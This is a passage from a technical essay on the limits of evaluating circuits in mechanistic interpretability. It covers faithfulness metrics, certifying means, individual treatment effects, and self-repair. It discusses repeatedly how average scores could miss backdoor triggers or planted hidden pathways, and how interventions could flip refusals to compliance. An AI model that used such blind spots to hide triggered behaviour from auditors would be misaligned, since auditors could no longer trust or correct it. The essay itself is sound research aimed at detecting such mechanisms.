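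A percentile is a safer summary than a mean, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples it takes to bound one. With 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper limit on the true 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence. A similar limit on the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9 percent confidence, takes 31,236 samples and still doesn't limit how bad the score can be on the worst 0.1 percent of inputs.

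### The model's own mistakes

In a larger study, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a rare group of prompts that the IOI circuit mostly gets wrong. They ran GPT-2 Small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which the model itself preferred the wrong name. They then checked whether the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit.

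The circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2 percent of the prompts that it got wrong. The circuit and the model disagreed on just over 1 percent of all prompts, and about 60 percent of those disagreements fell on the 0.9 percent of prompts where the model was wrong.

The model often makes these errors by a small margin, so a small disturbance can change its answer, and some loss of agreement is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. The gap in agreement shrank or disappeared in several tasks, but on IOI it remained for every circuit and ablation method they tested.

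They also found some of the missing parts through a search that added 63 entries to the circuit, each one an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors, up from 14.2 percent. Random additions of the same structure raised that figure to at most 41.3 percent. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, which would give a researcher who looked only at the average almost no reason to prefer it.

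The object in the sentence mattered here too. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object's position with the information from a matching prompt about a snack. This switched the circuit back to the right name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. Much of the effect ran through the S-Inhibition Heads, which were already in the original circuit but had been receiving different input. The experiment supports the suspicion that heads outside the published circuit respond to the object and change the answer on a small share of prompts, but it does not show which property of the object is responsible.

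When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in one automated circuit discovery method, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. Giving a neglected group more weight also requires knowing which prompts belong to it, which is easy for wrong answers on IOI and very hard for an unknown trigger.

### How the test itself changes the score

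The faithfulness scores being averaged also depend on how the test switches off, or ablates, the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that go into an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to replace a component's whole output or only single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

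For the IOI circuit, changing these choices moved the score well away from the published 87 percent. Replacing single connections at the positions the circuit specifies gave a median well above 100 percent. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and resample ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation. Researchers also choose how much of each selected component to keep. Most studies keep all of its outgoing connections, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as a weaker test than keeping only those selected during discovery.

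The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model and the circuit both have a logit difference of 4 on one prompt, while on another the model has 0.1 and the circuit 1.1. Averaging first gives 2.55/2.05, or 124 percent. Dividing first gives 100 percent and 1,100 percent, with a mean of 600 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

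Even with the method held fixed, scores varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores on IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* interprets this spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and urges researchers to report the worst case as well.

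Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give a more reassuring explanation for the outliers. The faithfulness score is a ratio whose denominator is the size of the model's own effect, which is close to zero on some prompts, as in the invented example. They found extreme scores even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over other prompts could not have caused them. The scores were usually worst on prompts where the model's effect was smallest, although the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They call this variation "largely benign".

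Other work runs into the same problem with division. *Query Circuits* (2025) finds the normalised score unreliable for explaining single queries from general datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and proposes a different measure. Rai and colleagues estimated how much the choice of test prompts alone can change a score. The median was 5.6 percentage points, but the estimate was about 122 points for one task on which the full model scored hardly better than the empty circuit.

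An extreme percentage on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a hidden pathway. This objection does not apply to the results on kisses and necklaces or on the model's errors, because they use KL divergence and a count of matching answers, and neither is divided by the model's effect.

Average ablation scores can also mislead researchers choosing between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits produced by four discovery methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better average KL score did worse on new prompts, where performance was mostly measured by how often a circuit gave the model's answer. In a separate test with edited versions of the greater-than circuit, such reversals occurred in 4.4 percent of pairs when the circuits were scored with resample ablation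 and 53.4 percent when they were scored with zero ablation.

Geng and colleagues attribute many reversals to the replacement signals, which give the remaining components inputs they would not receive in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected cases. But their measure of performance on new prompts is also an average under resample ablation, so a circuit that scores best on it could still fail on a rare group of prompts.

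### Certifying the mean

Even a well-chosen score has sampling error, and researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when satisfied. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a method for giving the average a valid guarantee despite both problems.

The researcher begins by declaring what the average is over. This means naming a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$ and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. For the IOI circuit, $\mathcal{D}$ might be randomly generated pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, $\Pi$ might always patch the same set of heads, and $Y$ might be the share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores. The quantity to certify is the true mean

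$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x,i) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[Y(x,i)]$$

If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the observed mean $\hat{\theta}_n$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|\hat{\theta}_n - \theta| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95 percent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. An interval of 0.01 on either side then takes $\ln(40)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,445 tests.

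This interval is not valid if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true mean. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval after every test, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true mean. It can be built by dividing the permitted error $\delta$ among the checks, allowing $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at test $n$. These amounts never total more than $\delta$, however long the testing continues. The resulting intervals are wider, and reaching 0.01 on either side now takes about 139,000 tests.

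A second construction needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the mean, it simulates a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler reaches 20. On an IOI circuit of 13 heads, this method certified a mean recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875.

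The certificate requires so few tests that it gives little information about rare inputs. If one prompt in a thousand used a different pathway, 102 random prompts would have a 90 percent chance of including none of them. The certificate would still be correct, since total failure on those prompts lowers the mean by at most 0.001. Asiaee also clips the score to the range from 0 to 1, which hides some failures. A patch that overshoots to 300 percent gets a perfect score, and one that pushes the answer the wrong way gets the same score as one that does nothing.

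### Sampling likely failures more often

Asiaee's method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. At each step, the sampler draws from a mixture

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q}$$

where $\tilde{q}$ favours suspected failures and $\alpha$ is the weight on it. Each result then counts with weight $w = \Pi(i)/q(i)$, which corrects for how often the sampler chose that intervention $i$.

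Suppose an intervention has probability 0.001 under $\Pi$ but 0.5 under $\tilde{q}$, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The sampler tries it in about 15 percent of tests, and each result gets a weight of about 0.0066. The product is 0.001, which matches the intervention's probability under $\Pi$. The researcher therefore sees many more failures, but they affect the certified mean no more than before. In tests on a small image classifier, a sampler of this kind that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that an explanation was poor, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling, and it took about three times as long to certify a good one.

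A greater limitation for hidden triggers is that the method adapts only its interventions. It still draws inputs independently from $\mathcal{D}$, so it never searches for unusual prompts.

### A separate target for each rare group

If a group makes up a share $p$ of the inputs, the overall mean disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\theta = (1-p)\,\theta_{\text{common}} + p\,\theta_{\text{rare}}$$

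A certificate that $\theta$ is at most 0.01 implies only that $\theta_{\text{rare}}$ is at most $0.01/p$, where $p$ is the rare group's prevalence. For a prevalence of 0.1 percent, that limit is 10, which is uninformative because the score cannot exceed 1. More tests do not help if the circuit has even slight faults on common inputs. The IOI circuit disagrees with the model on about 0.5 percent of the prompts that the model answers correctly, so its overall mean could never fall below the 0.1 percent needed to put a limit below 1 on $\theta_{\text{rare}}$ for such a group.

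The researcher can instead declare the group as its own input distribution and sample from it directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 prompts from the group are enough to estimate its mean to within 0.1. The 884 errors that Zhang and colleagues collected would give an estimate to within about 4.6 percentage points, which is narrow enough to distinguish 15.2 percent agreement from 99.5 percent. Testing many groups at once takes more prompts from each. Asiaee suggests dividing $\delta$ by the number of comparisons, which for 100 groups raises the requirement from 185 prompts per group to 415.

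This works for groups that someone can describe, such as prompts that are about romantic objects, are in a particular language or cause the model to err. It does not work for inputs that share an unknown trigger, because nobody can specify that group without knowing the trigger. Asiaee also notes that a certificate cannot establish whether the score measures the right thing, so even a precise interval is a poor guide to the mechanism if the score is a poor measure.

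### Proof over a whole region

Another approach replaces sampling with proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that can verify a property of a neural network for every input in a continuous region. They required the circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the full network's output on every input in the region. Their algorithm removed components from the network one at a time and kept each removal only if the software could still prove that the outputs met this requirement.

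They compared the proved circuits with circuits that the algorithm had checked only on sampled inputs. Across four image datasets, the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region in 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases. The proved circuits always did, and they were only slightly larger. However, for one dataset of small photographs, finding a proved circuit took about 50 minutes on average, while finding a sampled one took a quarter of a second. The networks were also tiny compared with language models.

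The regions were also small and covered slight changes to the pixels of chosen images. Adding a phrase to a prompt inserts or replaces whole tokens, which is a much larger change. A proof of this kind would cover a trigger only if the researcher had included prompts containing it in the region.

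## What can be known about an effect on a single input

In a medical trial, researchers have to average across patients because each patient takes either the old drug or the new one, and nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on the other. Researchers who study a neural network can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, so they can observe the effect on that prompt. The statistical theory of trials helps clarify what they gain from this and what they still cannot learn.

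### Potential outcomes

The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one year with a new surgery. These two figures are her potential outcomes, and the difference between them, a loss of three years, is her individual treatment effect. If Joyce gets the standard treatment, her doctors can't observe how long she would have lived with the surgery. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit.

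Trials get around the problem by averaging. If $Y(1)$ is a patient's outcome with the new treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome with the old one, the average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

The right-hand side needs only two separate averages, which can come from different patients. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the average effect is identifiable. But Holland warns that if effects vary widely between patients, the average may be irrelevant to any one of them, no matter how carefully researchers estimate it.

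### How many patients a treatment harms

Suppose every outcome is either good or bad, and a very large randomised trial finds that good outcomes rise from 90 percent with the old drug to 95 percent with the new one. The new drug harms a patient if that patient would have done well on the old drug but does badly on the new one. The trial results do not determine how many patients the new drug harms, because very different populations would produce the same results.

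| Type of patient | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Does well on either drug | 90% | 85% |
| Does badly on either drug | 5% | 0% |
| Does well only on the new drug | 5% | 10% |
| Does well only on the old drug (harmed) | 0% | 5% |

In both columns, 90 percent do well on the old drug and 95 percent on the new one. At most 5 percent can be harmed, because everyone harmed must be among the 5 percent who do badly on the new drug.

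Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the tightest possible bounds on this share, which he calls the fraction negatively affected (FNA). Let $X$ stand for what researchers know about a patient beforehand, $\mu(X,0)$ and $\mu(X,1)$ for the probability of a good outcome on the old and new drug among patients with those characteristics, and $\tau(X) = \mu(X,1) - \mu(X,0)$ for the average effect among them. Then

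$$-\mathbb{E}[\min(\tau(X), 0)] \;\leq\; \text{FNA} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[\min(\mu(X,0),\, 1-\mu(X,1))]$$

If researchers know nothing about the patients, the lower bound is $-\min(0.05, 0) = 0$ and the upper bound is $\min(0.90, 0.05) = 0.05$, as in the table. Econometricians call this partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) defines the sharp identification region as the set of all values that could have generated the observed data under the stated assumptions. Here the region runs from 0 to 5 percent, and enrolling more patients would not shrink it.

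### Narrowing the bounds

Knowing more about each patient can shrink the region. In this invented breakdown of 1,000 patients, the totals are still 900 good outcomes on the old drug and 950 on the new one.

| Group | Patients | Good on old drug | Good on new drug | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers of a gene variant | 200 | 180 | 160 | 20 | 40 |
| Advanced disease | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
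| Everyone else | 750 | 720 | 750 | 0 | 0 |

Good outcomes fall by 20 among the carriers, so the new drug harms at least 20 of them. It harms at most 40, because only 40 do badly on it. It can't harm the patients with advanced disease, because they never do well on the old drug. It harms no one in the last group, because they all do well on the new drug. The interval for the share of patients harmed therefore narrows from 0–5 percent to 2–4 percent.

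Kallus applied the bounds to a French trial of job counselling, in which a good outcome meant finding work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average rate of re-employment. The lower bound on the share of people harmed was zero when Kallus used no information about the participants. When he used information collected about them before the trial, the lower bound was above zero even after allowing for sampling error. The switch must therefore have harmed some people, though the bounds cannot be used to identify them.

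Bounds of this kind usually depend on a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the known characteristics, and a poor model can make the bounds wrong. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2026) presents a method for randomised experiments. Its bounds remain valid in large samples even when the model is badly wrong, although they may then be wider than necessary.

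Kallus also gives a formula for the average effect on the worst-affected fraction $\alpha$ of patients. With a sign in the printed version corrected, it is

$$\max\left\{-1,\; -\frac{\text{FNA}}{\alpha},\; 1 - \frac{1-\text{ATE}}{\alpha}\right\}$$

An effect of −1 means the drug turned a good outcome into a bad one. In the example, if researchers know nothing about the patients, the average effect on the worst-affected 1 percent could be anything from 0 to −1. A drug that improves outcomes by 5 percentage points on average could be harming every patient in that 1 percent. With the breakdown into groups, researchers can tell that the drug harms at least 2 percent of patients, so the average effect on the worst-affected 1 percent is exactly −1.

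### Running the same prompt twice

In the analogous experiment on a network, a prompt takes the place of the patient, and ablating an attention head takes the place of the new drug. The outcome is good if the right answer has the highest logit. As Asiaee notes, a network's output is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed, so a researcher can run each prompt with and without the ablation and see both potential outcomes. If the ablation raises the number of right answers out of 1,000 from 900 to 950, the researcher can check whether it fixed 50 answers and broke none, or fixed 100 and broke 50, and can then read the prompts whose answers it broke.

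Holland compares this kind of experiment to flicking a light switch. It works if the response does not depend on when the test happens (temporal stability) and the first test does not affect the second (causal transience). A network with fixed weights meets both conditions apart from small rounding errors, which can change with how the computer groups its calculations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured this noise in GPT-2 Small by rerunning prompts in reverse order and in batches of 7 instead of 16. For heads with no claimed role in the IOI task, only 111 of 268 measurements exceeded ten times the noise, so a tiny measured effect on one prompt may be just rounding error.

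By Kallus's Theorem 1, the share harmed is identifiable if and only if, for almost every value of $X$ on which the two treatment policies differ, the outcome is constant under at least one of the treatments. He calls such cases degenerate, because patients who share the same recorded characteristics usually have different outcomes. The last two groups in the table of 1,000 patients meet the condition, so their bounds are exact.

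If $X$ is the whole prompt, a deterministic model meets the condition everywhere, because the same prompt always produces the same outcome. Each probability $\mu$ is then either 0 or 1, which leaves four cases.

| Without ablation, $\mu(x,0)$ | With ablation, $\mu(x,1)$ | Contribution to lower bound | Contribution to upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
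| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two bounds are equal on every prompt, so their averages are also equal, and the share of prompts harmed is identifiable. This is an inference from the theorem, since Kallus writes about people and does not discuss interventions on neural networks.

We can run a prompt through the model again, but we can give a patient only one of the drugs. Describing patients in more detail would not remove this limit, because a description full enough to predict the outcome with certainty might fit only one patient.

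Circuit researchers therefore average effects across prompts by choice. The scores that discovery methods average are the effects on individual prompts, or estimates of them, which no medical trial could provide for individual patients.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more cautious about single prompts. They sort claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs. Using refusal as the example, the rungs are:

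1. **Association.** Certain internal values predict whether the model refuses.
2. **Intervention.** Changing those values changes how often the model refuses on a set of prompts.
3. **Counterfactual.** On this particular prompt, where the model complied, changing those values would have made it refuse.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for an intervention that specifies exactly which internal values to overwrite, because a researcher can run it. But the warning is fair for interventions that researchers can describe only by their meaning. For example, nobody knows exactly which internal values to change to find out what the model would have answered if it had not recognised a request as harmful.

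### Inputs nobody has tested

Rerunning a model shows an effect only on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a correct counterfactual claim about one forward pass does not extend to other inputs without further assumptions about how the model works.

If an ablation changes none of the answers on 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that it would change fewer than about 0.3 percent of answers overall. That still allows up to about 3,000 changes per million prompts, and these could be exactly the prompts that contain a trigger.

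Researchers often infer an effect on a single unit by assuming what Holland calls unit homogeneity, that two units would respond in the same way. Laboratory scientists make this plausible by preparing samples that look identical in every relevant respect, and circuit researchers do something similar by generating prompts from a template. Holland stresses that such preparation can never prove the assumption. The IOI prompts about kisses and necklaces came from the same templates as the rest, yet the published circuit failed badly on some of them. Comparing average effects between subgroups can show that an effect varies, but equal averages do not prove that it is constant.

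### Text sampled at random

Language models usually draw each token at random, so the same prompt can have different outcomes. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.90, and an intervention raises this to 0.95. These probabilities are the same as in the drug trial, so the intervention could turn a refusal into compliance anywhere from 0 to 5 percent of the time.

The exact figure depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into words. Let $u$ be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that without the intervention the model refuses when $u$ is below 0.90. If it refuses with the intervention when $u$ is below 0.95, no refusal becomes compliance. If it instead refuses when $u$ is above 0.05, 5 percent of draws turn a refusal into compliance. Under both rules, the model refuses 95 percent of the time with the intervention. The outcome is constant again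 only if $X$ includes the random draw as well as the prompt.

One way to hold the draws fixed is the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler adds a random number $g_v$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logit $\ell_v$ of every token $v$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + g_v)$$

This selects each token with its usual probability, but puts all the randomness in a list of numbers that researchers can store and reuse. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise that could have produced an existing text, then applies the same noise after an intervention to see how that text would have changed. In its experiments, common interventions had considerable unwanted side effects. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same idea to generate altered versions of student writing, replaying the noise after changing the model's input.

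*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) relies on this sampler's counterfactual stability, which means that an intervention can change a token only if it lowers that token's odds relative to another token. In the refusal example, the odds of refusing rise, so every refusal remains a refusal and the share harmed is zero.

That answer of zero is a fact about the model only if its sampler uses Gumbel noise. Otherwise, the zero follows from the choice of Gumbel noise for the analysis, because other samplers with the same probabilities would give other answers. For a single token, researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the token probabilities, which are deterministic. This is harder for a long output, because one changed token alters the input to every later step.

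### Agents that change their surroundings

Rerunning an AI agent that browses websites, sends messages or edits files can violate either of Holland's two conditions. Temporal stability fails if a website changes between the two runs. Causal transience fails if the agent emails a supplier in the first run, because the supplier may then answer the second email differently. Fixing the model's random draws solves neither problem. Researchers can restore a simulated environment to its starting point before each run, but they then learn the effect in the simulation, and real suppliers may respond differently.

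### The effect depends on the replacement

Holland also emphasises that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. A drug's effect compared with an older drug can differ from its effect compared with no drug. Similarly, an attention head's effect on a prompt depends on what replaces its output. The choice between zero and an average value changes per-input effects as well as faithfulness scores. Both results can be correct, because they measure the effect relative to different replacements.

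The same applies to sets of interventions. In one of Asiaee's examples, a test randomly swaps internal values between two inputs. Swapping each value with probability 0.1 tests an explanation under mild changes, while a probability of 0.5 makes the changes much more severe. An explanation that scores well on the mild test may score poorly on the severe one.

### States that no prompt produces

Some replacements put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example with two coordinates in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the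 centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods shifted internal states away from their natural distribution. These included reconstruction with SAEs and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions whose values can be swapped to produce an expected answer.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a stronger result about steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. A model accepts only a limited number of prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Under practical assumptions, adding a steering vector almost surely puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce exactly. Searches in three language models also failed to find a matching prompt.

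This result concerns exact matches. A steered state that does not match a natural one might differ only in a distant decimal place, and the model could process the two in the same way. Grant and colleagues therefore distinguish harmless differences, which do not change what later layers compute, from pernicious ones, which can activate pathways that natural inputs do not use. An intervention that creates a pernicious difference can produce the answer a researcher predicted through the wrong mechanism.

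In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could tell when an intervention worked through a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models and kept them inactive on every benchmark prompt. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them. In one task, the model had to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained with easily visible pathways present, it often used them, and 81 to 100 percent of its successes on this task came mainly through those pathways.

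Checking whether the patched state looked unusual did not help identify successes that used the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at this, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen had better results with a test that forces later neurons back into their natural range and measures how much of the answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their natural range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when just the combination of neuron values was unusual.

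In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one setting, where DAS searched for a way to switch a verb between singular and plural without using the directions known to carry that information. The interventions that relied on out-of-range neurons are only candidates for wrong mechanisms, because the true mechanism is unknown. The test can also miss pathways whose neurons all stay in range, so the low rates in the other models don't prove safety.

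The word "natural" is also a problem for someone looking for triggers. Liu and Chen defined it by the prompts in their benchmark, and any such definition depends on a sample. A trigger could produce a state that no ordinary prompt does, so discarding every unusual result as an artefact of patching might discard evidence of a backdoor.

### States that the experiment reaches

Kadu and colleagues define a patching experiment's reachable states as the states it visits, whether or not a real prompt could produce them. Two explanations that agree at every reachable state fit the experiment equally well, even if they disagree everywhere else.

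Suppose component A feeds component B, and their outputs on the original prompt are $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. When A changes, B recomputes its output as $b = 2a$. Consider two explanations of the model's output $y$:

$$y = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = b + (a-1)(b-2a)$$

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
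| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Patching A or B alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because the extra term is zero in every state this produces. The extra term is an interaction between A and B, so the effect of B depends on the state of A. Patching both components together distinguishes the explanations.

The missing term may be small in a real model. Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit by forcing the outputs of both heads. In the median run, changing the first head altered the second head's effect by an average of 2.62 percent of its typical size over 256 states. The largest change within each run had a median of 17.4 percent across runs. None of these states came from a triggered prompt.

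### Undisclosed assumptions

A claim about a mechanism therefore depends on the prompts, the replacement values and the states that the experiment reached. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers rarely state the assumptions that connect their measurements to such claims. None of the 10 well-known interpretability papers they examined had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none explicitly. Five supported a causal claim with a validation measure, such as faithfulness, without separately explaining why the measure justified the claim, and three more partly did so.

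Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. In a larger check, two people independently coded 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section on assumptions, and 19 to 26 substituted a validation measure for an explanation, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

The larger check supports only the narrower conclusion that abstracts seldom make the assumptions clear. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have seen a section on assumptions in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which further weakens the evidence.

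Lin and Liu propose that researchers say in a paper's abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, they suggest three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate dormant ones, and that the measured score captures the behaviour of interest.

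The first assumption fails when discovery drops a pathway, and the second fails for Liu and Chen's planted pathways. The first assumption is ambiguous unless researchers also specify the inputs, so a useful disclosure would state which population of inputs the claim covers, as Asiaee's method already requires.

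## Components whose effect depends on the rest of the model

Patching a single component can mislead even with the right prompt and an exact rerun. If another component makes up for the loss, the output barely changes and the patched component looks unimportant. If a component matters only while another one is active, its measured effect can be large or zero depending on the other's state. These measurements are accurate, but they describe the component in combination with the rest of the model and are easily misread as facts about the component alone.

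### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-studied example is in GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, where three Name Mover Heads copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating all three lowered the mean logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight Backup Name Mover Heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups along with the Name Movers did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

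Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported it for whole attention layers, where ablating one layer caused another to compensate. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might encourage redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when the head was ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

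Backup heads are only one cause of self-repair. GPT-2 Small also has Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. They suppress that name less when the Name Mover Heads are ablated, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in IOI to two of these negative heads. Another cause is LayerNorm, which divides the final vector by its size before the model computes logits. Ablating a head usually shrinks the vector, so LayerNorm scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30 percent of self-repair.

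The repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70 percent, which leaves about 30 percent of the main component's effect visible. A main component therefore tends to look weaker than it is, and its backup is more likely to be missed.

### Causes that single interventions miss

Philosophers encountered this problem before interpretability researchers did, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows one of their standard examples, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have broken the bottle, the breakage is overdetermined. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither rock broke it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later.

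Backup heads are a case of preemption, which is an easier problem than overdetermination because a researcher can ablate the components already found and look for new ones that start to matter. With overdetermination, the researcher has no known component to start from. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated full simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel causes in networks usually have additive effects, so each can be detected.

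Some components partly overlap. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated two early MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on the greater-than task. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat such relationships as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs and an OR gate needs only one, as in the toy network that Heimersheim and Nanda used to show how noising and denoising differ. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. Comparing the circuits found by noising and denoising shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates,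 and those found by both to ADDER gates.

Methods that use only noising can miss inputs to an OR gate. If A and B feed the gate, removing A alone changes nothing, so a greedy search that tests A first discards it. Removing B then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Methods that estimate each edge's effect separately, such as EAP, can miss both.

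Faithfulness scores do not reveal the omission, because one working input is enough to reproduce the gate's output. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in faithfulness between ordinary circuits and those found by combining noising with denoising. The combined circuits did better on a test of whether removing the circuit from the model destroys the behaviour.

In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, while AND gates joined components with different functions. This sorting is approximate. Comparing the two circuits mislabels some ADDER edges if one circuit has many more edges than the other, and the proportion of each gate type varied with the discovery method.

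### Splitting a patching result in two

Real components seldom behave like clean logic gates, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the dependence as a number. Let $a$ be the original prompt, $a'$ the altered one and $M$ the component. $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the model's scores on the two prompts. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the score when the model runs on $a$ but $M$ has its value from $a'$, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the reverse. These four runs give three quantities:

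$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

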